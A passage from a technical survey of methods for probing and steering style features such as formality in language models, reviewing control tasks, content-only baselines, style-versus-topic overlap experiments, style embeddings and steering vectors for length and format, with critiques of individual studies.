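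Low selectivity is hard to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task simply memorises, so the task has little in common with language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that looked unselective because it scored 74.48% on random tags, but other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper questions the premise that activations contain no information about random labels. If an activation identifies its word clearly, any word-by-word labelling is easy to learn from it.

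The same problem affects one of Li and Subramani's results. Their probes identified a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") with 80 to 100% accuracy in early layers, but with selectivity near zero. For inflection, such as past tense or plural, selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6. They conclude that surface correlations explain most of the success with dictionary forms. But a word like "walked" almost always has the same dictionary form, just as it always has the same random label in the control task, so the two tasks are nearly the same and selectivity was likely to be near zero from the start. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats low selectivity as a sign that nobody can tell what the probe has used.

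The idea needs some adjustment for style because formality belongs to a whole text. If every text gets its own random label, no probe can do better than chance on new texts, so the control labels have to follow something that recurs, such as the author. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with position. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will correct the model's answer when inserted while the model is answering directly. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control gives every position a random label. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 of the main probes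 did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average AUC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

The second control would suit a formality probe. Suppose 90% of one author's texts are formal and 10% of another's are. A probe that only recognises the authors is right 90% of the time, both before and after the labels are shuffled within each author. If the real probe scores 92%, only two points can be due to formality.

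### Baselines and new domains

A control task tests for memorising, but it does not show whether the probe has found formality or a confound such as length. The simplest check for that is a baseline that uses only the suspected confound. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) predicts the language level of learners' essays from activations. Its baseline is a set of decision trees given only essay length, average sentence length and average word length. If the baseline matches the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model represents anything subtler. For style, a second useful baseline counts words and ignores their order.

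A baseline can perform well by using part of the style itself rather than a confound. For example, a word-counting classifier that relies on "can't" is using a feature of casual style, and one that relies on length is using part of what makes text wordy.

Testing on a new domain is more demanding, because many confounds hold only within one dataset. A formality probe trained on emails should still work on product reviews. The essay probes failed a test of this kind, as their paper's title announces. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) expresses such a failure as a number:

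gap = AUC on the training register − AUC on another register

Its probes predict whether a medical answer is correct and are trained only on textbook prose. They are then tested on the same facts restated in other registers. Equal performance on the textbook prose and the restated versions would mean that register makes no difference. A test of a style probe should instead change the content and keep the style the same.

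In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) combined several such checks. Grammaticality is not usually considered a style feature, but it also concerns form more than content. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made damaged copies by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring tokens. They then trained logistic probes on the last-token activations of six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Insertion lengthens a sentence and deletion shortens it, so length alone predicts the label poorly. One weakness is that an insertion can fall after the final full stop, which makes the last token a random word and the damage easy to detect.

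The first check tested the probe on a different kind of sentence, from three human-made collections with subtler errors, such as "The cats licked itself." On two of them, BLiMP and CoLA, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B reached AUCs of 0.76 and about 0.81. The usual measure of acceptability, the probability that the model assigns to the sentence, had AUCs of about 0.60 and 0.69. A probe that relied only on random words at the end of sentences could not have reached these AUCs.

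The second check used pairs that the probe ought to fail to separate, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", where both sentences are grammatical but the first is more plausible. Sentence probability separated these pairs better than the probe did, so the probe was not simply detecting unlikely sentences. The probe's scores also correlated only moderately with sentence probability, between 0.09 and 0.47 depending on the model and the collection.

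Wang, Qiu and colleagues also applied their English probes to six other languages. For Gemma-2-9B, the probe's AUC was 0.83 in Swedish and 0.65 in Russian, compared with 0.66 and 0.47 for sentence probability. But on Dutch sentence pairs, sentence probability identified the grammatical sentence more often than the probe did in all four models they tested.

Researchers could run the same series of tests on a formality probe. They should test it on new domains, other languages, and pairs of texts that are equally formal but differ in length or subject. The probe should give both texts in each pair about the same score.

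They also selected about 0.01% of the coordinates across all layers, and probes that used only these still worked well. Probes on random coordinates did worse, but still much better than chance. A probe can therefore succeed on coordinates that have no special role, so its success alone doesn't show where a feature is located.

### Information present and information used

All these checks test what information the activations contain. A model may encode a text's style but not use that information when it writes. To find out whether the model uses it, a researcher has to alter that information and see whether the output changes.

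In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) studied models that contain the same readable information but perform very differently. The models judge whether two passages have the same authors. Three of them are versions of ModernBERT-base, an encoder, which turns a passage into vectors instead of continuing it. One version averages each passage's token vectors and compares the averages, and it placed the right passage among its top 20 results 12.1% of the time. The other two, which compare individual tokens or neighbouring pairs of tokens, did so 48.5% and 49.7% of the time.

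Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes at each of 23 layers to predict nine kinds of stylistic measure:

- word length
- capital letters
- variety of vocabulary
- punctuation
- function words such as "the" and "we"
- sentence length
- hedging
- citations
- connectives

They trained the probes on 10,000 passages, tested them on 2,000, and reported R², the share of the variation in a measure that the probe predicts. The results were nearly identical in all three versions and much the same in E5, an off-the-shelf document-search encoder that had no training on authorship. The best R² for word length was between 0.575 and 0.580 in all four models. For the frequency of "the", it was 0.496 in every model, which is oddly exact for networks with different training.

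The probes recovered these features equally well from a model that found the right passage 12% of the time and from one that found it 50% of the time, but only moderately well in both cases. They recovered little more than half of the variation in average word length, which a few lines of code can compute exactly.

To find where the models use authorship information, Kulumba and colleagues took the passage by the wrong authors, ran it through a model, and replaced its activations at one layer with those from the passage by the right authors. If the model then ranked the passages correctly, they counted the information as consolidated at that layer. For each model, they used only the cases, out of 148, that it had ranked correctly before the replacement. The averaging model passed their threshold at layer 10, and the other two passed it at layers 15 and 16.

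This part of the study is less convincing. If the swap replaces all activations at a layer, everything after that layer should match the run on the right passage, so a swap at any layer should restore the correct ranking. The reported curves stay near or below chance in early layers, which is hard to explain unless the swap was partial. The swap also transfers everything about a passage at once, so it cannot show whether a model relies on punctuation, word length or any other single measure.

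*It's How You Ask* (2026) used probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to detect whether a prompt used wording associated with men or with women. Their accuracy was 96.2% at layer 1 and 98.8% at layer 5. Probes for the gender of the name at the end of the prompt also performed best at layer 5. Changing the wording affected the model's answers, but changing the name had no measurable effect, even though the name's gender was present in the activations. The effect of wording can't be attributed to the feature the probes detect alone, because changing the wording also changes many other features.

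The effect of an intervention also needs to be measured independently of the probe. Li and Subramani added the difference between the "-ing" and "-ed" means to the activation for a word such as "jumped", and their probe usually classified the result as "-ing". But in the two-group formula above, adding v always raises the probe's score, whatever the rest of the model does with the changed activation. Their result describes the geometry of the activations and doesn't show whether the model would write "jumping".

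### Switching off literary neurons

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Atomic Literary Styling*, tested the gap between reading a style and producing it. He compared Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with an imitation by GPT-4 and recorded how GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters, responded to each. He examined 32,768 *neurons*, the individual units inside the MLPs of the last eight layers, and found that 27,122 differed between the two texts at p < 0.05. Most of the strongest were more active on Melville. He then set some of these neurons to zero while the model generated text, and scored the output on short words, sentence length and commas. Switching off neurons in layer 21 changed the score as follows:

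| Neurons switched off | Change in style score |
|---|---|
| 1 | −13.4% |
| 2 | about 0 |
| 5 | −8.0% |
| 10 | +10.8% |
| 20 | +14.0% |
| 50 | +25.7% |

Removing 50 of the neurons that best distinguished Melville from the imitation raised the score from 0.793 to 0.997. Enkhbayar concludes that neurons that respond to literary text may make it harder for the model to write such text. They might, for example, detect a style and make the model less likely to produce it.

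The sample is too small to support this. All the texts came from one story and one imitation, which he cut into 156 and 153 overlapping chunks of 512 tokens. A story of 14,000 words has roughly 19,000 tokens, so the stated overlap of 128 tokens would yield only about 50 chunks. A count of 156 roughly fits if each chunk began 128 tokens after the previous one, which would mean that neighbouring chunks shared three quarters of their text. Either way, the significance tests counted the same words more than once, which helps explain how 83% of the neurons could pass. He also gives the largest effect size as 1.4 in one part of the paper and 3.12 in another.

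The generation test was even smaller, with three prompts, all from *Bartleby*, and 250 tokens for each. Enkhbayar reports no human ratings and no comparison with randomly chosen neurons. His score is also a doubtful measure of literary style. In the sample he prints, the unmodified model continues the first prompt almost word for word as Melville did, so it had little room to become more like Melville. Short words, longer sentences and commas also became more frequent in another experiment, where he amplified Melville-preferring neurons instead of switching them off. Because these opposite interventions moved the score the same way, it may be responding to disturbance in general.

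The experiment does not show that these neurons hinder literary writing, but it also gives no reason to think they produce it. A better version would use many authors and prompts from other books, switch off the same number of random neurons for comparison, and have readers judge the results without knowing which text is which.

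## Separating style from topic

A probe trained to distinguish formal court rulings from casual football forum posts can succeed by recognising law and football instead of formality. An ordinary test set does not reveal this, because its rulings and posts cover the same topics as the training data. Baselines and tests on new domains can reveal the problem, and researchers can also measure it by controlling which topics appear with which styles.

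### Measuring how much content two styles share

In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues turn the amount of shared content into a setting that they can vary. Their texts are passages from English Bible translations, and each translation counts as a style. They define the *overlap* between styles as

α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

Here S is the style of a text and C is its content, meaning the passage it translates. The *entropy* H(S) is the uncertainty about the style before one knows anything about the text. For two equally common styles it is 1 bit, the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. The *mutual information* I(C; S) is how much knowing the passage reduces that uncertainty. If each passage occurs in only one style, the passage determines the style, so I = 1 bit and α = 0. If every passage occurs equally often in both styles, it provides no information about the style,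 so I = 0 and α = 1.

For example, suppose that each of two styles has 100 passages and that 40 of these are the same in both. There are 200 texts in total. For the 80 texts of shared passages, knowing the passage leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about the style. For the other 120 it leaves none. The average uncertainty that remains is

(80 × 1 + 120 × 0) / 200 = 0.4 bits

so I = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 bits and α = 1 − 0.6/1 = 0.4, the same as the shared fraction. Someone who knew only which passages occur in which style would be right about all of the 120 texts and, by guessing, about half of the 80. That makes 80% correct without any knowledge of style.

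Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure counts only identical passages. Two random halves of the Bible have α = 0, even though they cover much the same topics and topic would hardly help to tell them apart. For texts that do not come in pairs, a researcher could let C stand for a topic label instead. Suppose half the texts are about law and half about sport, and 90% of the law texts but only 10% of the sport texts are formal. Knowing the topic then reduces the uncertainty about style from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so α has a middling value of 0.47 even though topic is a severe confound that predicts the style 90% of the time by itself.

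### The overlap experiment

Liu and colleagues cut the translations into five-verse passages and kept the test passages separate from the training passages. They built six versions of each set, with α from 0 to 1, then trained a classifier on each training version and tested it on every test version. The classifier was RoBERTa-large, an encoder, and they adjusted all its weights. They had excluded translations with giveaways such as unusual spelling or simplified language, so the remaining differences in style were subtle.

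The table shows the accuracy for two translations, the American Standard Version and the Darby Bible, averaged over three runs. Guessing would give 50%.

| Overlap in training | Tested at α = 0 | Tested at α = 0.4 | Tested at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9% | 63.8% | 55.3% |
| 0.2 | 88.5% | 81.5% | 65.4% |
| 0.4 | 84.2% | 91.5% | 75.5% |
| 0.6 | 84.8% | 88.9% | 81.8% |
| 0.8 | 85.6% | 85.3% | 86.7% |
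| 1 | 87.4% | 88.6% | 86.7% |

The classifier trained without overlap scored 94.9% under matched conditions, the highest figure in the table, so a researcher with only the matched scores would have picked it. But it had learned the least about style. It scored 55.3%, barely better than guessing, when both translations covered the same passages and topic no longer helped. The classifier trained with full overlap scored between about 86% and 89% on all six test versions.

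With 80% of the passages shared, the classifier did as well on the hardest test as with all of them shared. With five translations instead of two, full overlap did slightly better than 80% overlap (79.2% against 76.3%), and the accuracy of the classifier trained without overlap fell from 96.0% to 52.1%. Guessing among five translations would give 20%, so that classifier had learned some style along with the topics.

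The test passages were new to the classifiers, so memorizing passages could not have helped them. The likely explanation is that Liu and colleagues assigned the unshared passages to the translations in sequence. If the passages were in biblical order, one translation received earlier books and the other later ones, in both training and testing. The classifiers could then identify the translation from a name such as Moses or Jesus. If they had assigned the passages at random, the collapse would probably have been milder. Unmatched texts do the most harm when the two groups also differ in topic, as most natural collections do.

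### Retrieving content from a style classifier

The accuracies show that the classifier trained without overlap relied on content. Liu and colleagues also measured how much content each classifier's internal representation held, using a *content-retrieval probe*:

1. They froze the classifier and recorded the 256 numbers that it computes for each passage just before its decision.
2. They trained two linear maps, one per translation, that reduce these to 64 numbers. The training pulls the two versions of the same passage together and pushes different passages apart.
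3. For each passage in one translation, they looked up the nearest passage in the other. The probe succeeds if the two are the same passage.

The probe found the right passage more than 70% of the time for classifiers trained without overlap, and less than 10% of the time for those trained with full overlap. The same trend appeared on two other translations that were not in the classifiers' training data. At the start of training, the probe did well on all the classifiers because RoBERTa already represents content. By epoch 20 of 50, its success rate had fallen below 20% with full overlap but was still above 80% without overlap. The full-overlap classifiers still recognised style, so they had not lost all information about the text.

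A representation that scores low on this probe may still contain topic information. It might distinguish laws from stories but be too coarse to pick out one passage among many. Here the drop in accuracy shows that the classifier uses the content, which a high score alone would not prove.

### What carries over to linear probes and steering vectors

These results come from classifiers trained by updating every weight. Training a linear probe does not change the language model, so it cannot remove content from the activations. A retrieval probe on the activations could find the passage regardless of the overlap in the style probe's training set. That overlap can only affect which direction the style probe learns. Liu and colleagues leave generative models to future work, so applying their result to linear probes on such models is only an inference.

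The argument is fairly strong, though. A linear probe also minimises its error on the training texts, and it gives weight to any direction that helps, including topic. In a difference of means, shared passages cancel if activations are sums of feature vectors, so only the unshared ones contribute a difference in topic:

v = (style gap) × d(style) + (1 − α) × (topic gap between the unshared passages) × d(topic)

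where α is the shared fraction. At α = 0.4, the vector keeps 60% of the topic gap, and at α = 0.8 it keeps 20%. Adding matched pairs to an unmatched collection therefore dilutes the topic component gradually, and it disappears entirely only when every text has a partner or when the unshared texts happen to have the same topics.

### A content-only baseline for an author's style

Separating style from topic is harder for individual authors, because nobody has written the same abstract in the style of 200 researchers. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model write abstracts of machine-learning papers in the style of each paper's author. They scored the results with a classifier that attributes an abstract to one of 203 authors. It converts the abstract into a vector, finds the three nearest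 example abstracts and picks the author by majority vote.

Before using the classifier, they checked what it responds to:

| Abstracts | Attributed to the target author |
|---|---|
| The author's real abstracts | 53.2% |
| A model's abstracts of the same papers, with no information about the author | 31.0% |
| A model's abstracts of other authors' papers, in the target author's style | 0.3% |
| Random guessing | 0.5% |

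The model wrote the abstracts in the second row from bullet-point outlines of the papers, without any examples of the author's writing. The classifier still identified the right author 31.0% of the time, about 60 times the chance rate, so a paper's topic is evidently a good clue to who wrote it.

The proper baseline for judging an imitation is therefore 31.0%, the score of the unstyled abstracts. Every method in the study wrote about the target author's own papers, so the content helped all of their scores. The unstyled abstracts came from the same outlines and the same model, so they differ from the imitations mainly in that no style was deliberately added. Steering scored 34.5%, which is 3.5 points above the baseline out of a possible 22.2, a much smaller gain than a comparison with chance would suggest.

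Popp and colleagues call the figure a reference point, not a strict lower bound. One method, which put example abstracts in the prompt, scored only 28.1%. The unstyled abstracts also read like a chat model's writing, so a method could raise its score by sounding more human in general, as with StyleVector. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that they have no control for this. One control would be to steer each abstract with a different author's vector and see whether the score rises as much.

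The baseline also depends on the set of authors. For 328 authors who were new to the classifier, it was 22.9%, compared with 41.5% for real abstracts. A researcher therefore has to measure the baseline again for each set of authors.

The third row of the table is harder to interpret. When the model was meant to write about other people's papers in the target author's style, the classifier almost never named that author. Perhaps the classifier cannot recognise a style when the subject is unfamiliar, or the model failed to carry the style over to new subjects. Testing the classifier on real abstracts in which the same author writes about an unusual subject could help settle this.

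### Embeddings trained to ignore content

A *style embedding* is a vector for a whole text, produced by a network trained to place texts with similar styles close together. Researchers often train such networks to place texts by the same author close together and texts by different authors far apart. Wegmann and colleagues trained one on Reddit posts and tried to keep it from relying on topic by choosing each different-author pair from the same conversation, where both posts were likely to be about the same thing. For comparison, they trained other networks with different-author pairs from the same subreddit (a Reddit forum on one subject) or from anywhere on Reddit. The table gives each network's AUC at telling same-author pairs from different-author pairs.

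| Source of different-author pairs in training | Tested on random pairs | Tested on same-conversation pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Same subreddit | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Same conversation | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The pattern resembles the one in the Bible experiment. The network trained without any control did best on the easy test and worst on the hard one.

However, the hard test reverses the topic cue rather than just removing it. All of its different-author pairs share a conversation, while only 27% of its same-author pairs do, so a similar topic suggests *different* authors. This reversal may explain part of the fall to 0.58. The network trained on same-conversation pairs could have learned the reversed cue, but it would then have done worse on random pairs. It scored slightly higher on those, so it probably relied little on topic in either direction.

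Conversations are only a rough stand-in for content. Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *StyleDistance*, point to a same-author pair in that training data in which both posts praise a Spider-Man game. They instead had GPT-4 write 100 pairs of near-paraphrases for each of 40 style features, such as active voice, contractions and emojis. They combined these into triplets. For example:

- the anchor a is an active sentence about a handbag
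- the positive p is an active sentence about tropical diseases
- the negative n is the handbag sentence in the passive voice

The network f then learns to minimise

loss = max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + 0.1)

The loss reaches zero only if the handbag sentence is at least 0.1 closer to the sentence about diseases than to its own paraphrase. In half the triplets, the negative is a paraphrase of the positive instead, so the network also learns to compare texts on different subjects.

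They tested the result on STEL-or-Content, a task by Wegmann and colleagues. For example, given a formal sentence, the embedding has to place it closer to a formal sentence about something else than to an informal version of the same sentence. The last column averages five features.

| Embedding | Formality | Contractions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, no style training | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
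| Wegmann and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| StyleDistance | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| StyleDistance, GPT-4 pairs only | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

Training on paraphrases raised the average, but content still outweighed style about 70% of the time. Formality was the exception. Plain RoBERTa scored 0.90 on an easier version of the task where content didn't compete with style, so it represents these styles well, but content has more influence on the distances. The improvement also depends on which features are used in training. When Patel and colleagues trained on 34 of the 40 features, the average fell from 0.31 to 0.22 and the score for contractions fell to 0.00.

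*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) benchmarks style embeddings alongside LLM judges. Researchers can use these embeddings to score a steered text by measuring its distance from texts in the target style. However, the distance may also shrink because the steering moved the text towards the target author's favourite topics.

Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, show how much content style embeddings can retain. They made up short reviews that paired a food or drink at random with positive or negative adjectives. A classifier that received only the StyleDistance embedding told food from drink with 97% accuracy, and one that received the embedding by Wegmann and colleagues reached 96%, where guessing would give 50%. These sentences are so short that the item is a large part of each one, and content that a classifier can detect need not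 have much effect on the distances between embeddings. But the STEL-or-Content scores measure those distances directly, and content usually affected them more than style did. A score from a style embedding therefore needs a content-only baseline as much as a classifier's score does.

### Removing facts before building the vector

Another approach removes content from the texts before they reach the model. An old version in authorship research analyzes only supposedly neutral features such as function words, but Wegmann and colleagues cite evidence that even these can vary with content. The survey *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) also describes a method that keeps all the words but adjusts each word's weight according to its association with a topic.

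*Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI* (Shrivastava, Nandu and Mundotiya, 2026) applies the idea to steering a customer-support model towards an empathetic or a formal tone. Its contrast set has placeholders for customer names, order numbers, products and problems, so no particular name or product can enter the vector. When a customer's message arrives, a program also replaces the facts in it, such as the name Alex or the order number ORD-1234, with placeholders. The steered model writes a reply, and the program puts the facts back.

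Replacing topic words with placeholders should help most when the two groups of texts are unrelated, since matched pairs already share their facts. The rest of the topic remains, so a text without the word "headphones" may still mention a battery that will not charge.

Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether the facts survive in the reply by comparing replies to 100 messages with and without the placeholder step, using the same steering vector both times. Most did not survive. For the empathetic tone, the replies contained on average 0.56% of the facts with the step and none without it. Because the vector never changed, the experiment does not show whether the placeholders make a purer one. A direct test would build one vector from masked texts and another from the originals, then compare how far each shifts the topic of the output.

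### When "style" became grammar

Controlling content can also go wrong by narrowing the style. Wibisono and Wang tried to split the embedding of a news headline into a content part and a style part. They collected 20,000 headlines and had Llama 3.1 8B write two versions of each, one that kept the content and changed the style, and one meant to keep the style and change the content. For the second, they prompted the model to preserve the grammatical skeleton and write about a university. For example, a headline in which Whoopi Goldberg tells racist fantasy fans to "get a job" became one in which academic critics advise entitled student protesters to "secure a scholarship".

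They then trained a network with three losses. The first encouraged it to reconstruct the original embedding from the content and style parts, the second to give similar content parts to headlines with the same content, and the third to give similar style parts to headlines with the same style. The network could reconstruct embeddings, but it did not separate style from content. They reported that the style part mostly captured grammatical structure. When they combined the content of "West Australians boast about their abundance of lettuce" with the style of a headline that began "How to invest in sustainable food", the result was "How to farm in Australian wildlife: Sexy New Zealand." It copied the second headline's opening and colon but did not mention lettuce.

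The failure comes from the training pairs. Headlines with the same grammatical structure usually have a similar style, but headlines with quite different grammar can also share a style, such as sensational or dry. The training never rewarded the network for grouping those together. Such a method generally learns whatever its "same style" examples have in common. If those examples were formal sentences that all began with "I regret to inform you", the network could learn the phrase rather than formality.

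Wibisono and Wang judged the headlines by reading examples and did not report how often the separation failed. On their made-up food and drink reviews, a similar method separated style from content almost perfectly. Classifiers recovered the item from the style part with 52% accuracy and the sentiment from the content part with 53%, both close to guessing. But in those reviews the style was a few adjectives and the content was a single noun, and the success did not carry over to real headlines.

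### Can every style be separated from content?

One objection is that some styles cannot be separated from content. Sometimes the data cause the problem. Wibisono and Wang give the example of a collection in which every positive review is about food and every negative one is about drinks. No method could reliably distinguish sentiment from topic using these texts alone. A researcher can fix this by collecting negative reviews of food and positive reviews of drinks.

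Some styles are inherently hard to separate from content. A sarcastic sentence, for example, means something different from what it literally says, so a sincere paraphrase has to change either the literal claim or the intended meaning. Patel and colleagues include sarcasm among their 40 features but concede that it blurs the line between style and content. For such features, they aimed only for paraphrases that were as close as possible.

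How far style can be separated from topic is a matter of degree, which researchers can measure for each style and collection. For example, Wibisono and Wang took comments about family and relationships and simulated an outcome that depended only on whether a comment was formal. They then looked for ways of splitting the comments that captured the effect. The best split by topic scored 0.24 and a feature learned from text embeddings scored 1.4, while a perfect split by formality would have scored 2.0. Topic was therefore a poor substitute for formality in this collection, though it would be an excellent one in a mixture of court rulings and football posts.

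Such measurements require deciding what counts as content, and for some features the result depends entirely on that decision. If the content of a restaurant review is the dish, then "awesome pizza" and "awful pizza" form a matched pair, and a researcher can raise the overlap between positive and negative reviews to 1 by collecting more reviews. If the content also includes the reviewer's verdict, a positive and a negative review can never have the same content, so the overlap stays at 0 however much data the researcher collects.

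## Separating style from length, register and format

Two versions of a text can share every fact and still differ in length, layout and register. Even the closely matched messages about Thursday's meeting differed slightly in length.

### Why length survives matched content

Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, measured how asking for a style changes the length of a reply. They gave GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct the opening messages of conversations, with and without a line such as "Please be polite in your response." For each of twelve styles, they recorded how often the styled reply had more words than the neutral one. A style with no effect on length would score about 50%.

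| Requested style | Styled reply is longer |
|---|---|
| Engaging | 74.6% |
| Outgoing | 71.5% |
| Impartial | 42.6% |
| Efficient | 20.9% |

Prompts for expert or detailed replies typically produced longer replies in more than 70% of comparisons, while prompts for concise replies did so in fewer than 21%. Prompts for impartiality changed length the least. These results come from prompts rather than steering vectors, but researchers use similar prompts when they build contrast sets from opposite instructions. An "outgoing" vector from such a set would include a length component even though both sides answer the same questions.

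Filtering the answers with an LLM judge can widen the gap in length. Cho and colleagues found that longer replies generally scored higher for friendliness and empathy, so keeping only the answers with high friendliness scores may select the longer ones.

If the researcher pools the tokens of all responses, as *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) does, length can also bring back a difference in topic that matching had removed. Suppose a contrast set has one question about law and one about cooking. The formal answers have 300 and 100 tokens respectively, and both casual answers have 100. Law then supplies 75% of the formal tokens but only 50% of the casual ones, so the vector points partly towards law. Averaging within each answer first prevents this.

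### Formality as a bundle of features

Linguists have long known that features of register move together. In *Variation across Speech and Writing*, from 1988, Douglas Biber counted 67 linguistic features in a collection of spoken and written English. He then applied factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of features that rise and fall together from text to text. He called the resulting scales dimensions. Several of them bear on formality:

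- *Involved versus informational.* Contractions, "I", "you" and verbs such as "think" mark the involved end. Nouns, prepositions and long words mark the informational end.
- *Explicit versus situation-dependent reference.* Relative clauses and nouns made from verbs, such as "completion", mark the explicit end. Adverbs of time and place, such as "here" and "later", mark the other.
- *Abstract versus non-abstract.* The passive voice and connectives such as "however" mark abstract writing.

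A text can be formal on one scale and unremarkable on another. In Biber's data, official documents and professional letters both scored high on explicit reference. But official documents were among the most informational texts, while professional letters lay near the middle of that scale, since a letter still addresses someone as "you". If a model represents these dimensions separately, a formality vector is a weighted sum:

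v = (gap in information density) × d(informational) + (gap in explicitness) × d(explicit) + (gap in abstraction) × d(abstract) + …

How heavily a formality vector weights each feature depends on the texts used to build it. A vector built from official documents and chat messages would push strongly towards dense noun phrases, while one built from business letters and chat messages would push less towards them and more towards courtesy. A researcher could call either one "formality", so some disagreement between formality vectors may come from the choice of register and not from a defect in the method.

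Biber counted features per 1,000 words, so his dimensions do not include total length. A two-line legal notice and a forty-page contract can have similar profiles. Matching texts on length therefore does not control for register, or vice versa.

Whether register is a confound depends on the purpose of the vector. Someone who wants a model to draft contracts wants all the features of that register, including numbered clauses and long sentences, and a vector without them would be less useful. Someone who wants phone notifications in a formal tone needs them to stay short, so length and layout are confounds. A researcher who claims that a model has a single direction for formality has to show that the vector's effect does not come from one feature, such as the absence of contractions. Statistics cannot determine which features belong to the target, so the researcher has to list them before building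 the contrast set.

### Length and format as steerable features

A length term in a style vector would matter little if adding it to the activations had no effect on the output. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, showed that it can have a large one. Their contrast set consists of requests, not finished texts. Both requests in a pair contain the same query, for example for facts about the footballer Lionel Messi, and one adds an instruction, for example to answer in JSON, a format for structured data. They recorded the activations at the last token of each request, before the model had written anything, and computed

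v = average of [h(query with instruction) − h(query)]

u = v / ‖v‖

They then added cu to the activations at one layer and at every token. For format, they chose c so that the activation reached its usual value on prompts with the instruction:

c = (average of h · u on prompts with the instruction) − (h · u now)

An activation that is already at this value gets no push, and one far below it gets a large push.

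"Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering" tests Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2 on IFEval, a set of prompts with constraints that a program can check. When the prompt did not mention the format, the models satisfied the constraint about 10% of the time without steering and about 30% of the time with it. When the prompt did mention the format, the models complied 60 to 90% of the time without steering, and steering noticeably helped two of the four. For writing entirely in capitals or in lower case, steering alone worked better than a written instruction on Phi-3 and the smaller Gemma model. Steering hardly ever helped with putting a title in angle brackets, and it sometimes produced a string of brackets instead.

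For length, they built one vector from 50 queries with and without requests such as "Be concise", and added it to Phi-3 at layer 12. One prompt asked for a film plot involving a dream, a fist fight and a superpower. The steering strength changed the answer as follows:

| Strength c | Sentences | Words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 324 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
| 40 | 1 | 23 |

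Answers to 50 prompts showed the same trend, and a vector derived from requests for long answers made answers longer. On 200 other prompts that set a maximum of one to five sentences, steering at c = 20 significantly improved compliance with every limit. A "casual" vector that contains some of the conciseness direction should therefore also shorten the text.

Even these vectors contained unintended content. Stolfo and colleagues multiplied each vector by the matrix that turns activations into token scores to see which tokens it promotes. For the instruction to answer in Urdu, the top tokens were "Islam", "Pakistan" and "Pak". Both sides of the comparison used the same queries, so these associations must have come from the instruction. Vectors for instructions *not* to use a word often promoted that word. Subtracting a vector for including the word worked better.

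### Vectors that track the answer's index

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, used multiple-choice tests to find out what a vector affects, because the format of these tests is easy to change while everything else stays the same. Their main dataset, NormBank, classifies behaviour in a given situation as taboo, normal or expected. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. To build a vector from taboo to expected, they took the activations at the last token before the answer and subtracted those for prompts about taboo behaviour from those for prompts about expected behaviour. All the prompts used to build the vector listed A as taboo, B as normal and C as expected.

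They then froze the vector and changed what the letters stood for. If A now means "expected", a vector for the meaning should make A more likely. A vector for the old answer letter should still favour C. They measured the change in

margin = log p(target answer) − log p(source answer)

and subtracted the change that random vectors of the same length caused. With the original letters, the margin rose by 4.63 on average over four models. Under the five other assignments, the margin between the *old letters* still rose by 3.00 to 4.13. The margin between the *intended meanings* changed by anything from −0.97 to 2.18, so steering sometimes pushed the model away from the intended answer.

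In a larger test, they also shuffled the order of the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3. The vector's effect carried over from C to Z and to 3, though more weakly. It depended mainly on the answer's *index*, its place in the sequence of labels, rather than on the row in which the option appeared. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where the effect on meaning was larger by 0.65. On a dataset of logical relations between sentences, the index again had the larger effect in three models and meaning again had the larger effect in Qwen. On a third dataset, which rates actions as bad, ok or good, meaning had the larger average effect under all five assignments. That experiment used other layers and another strength, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

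*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. After the output labels changed, unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse to match.

The contrast set can also contain a confound that isn't visible from reading it. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a vector for Gemma-3-4B that was meant to favour correct answers. On new questions, it favoured whichever answer the model already gave a higher probability, right or wrong. Style vectors could have a similar problem. A chat model probably assigns a higher probability to polite, orderly prose than to slang, so a formality vector might partly represent how probable the text is under the model. Comparing the model's probabilities for the two groups of texts would show whether they differ in this way.

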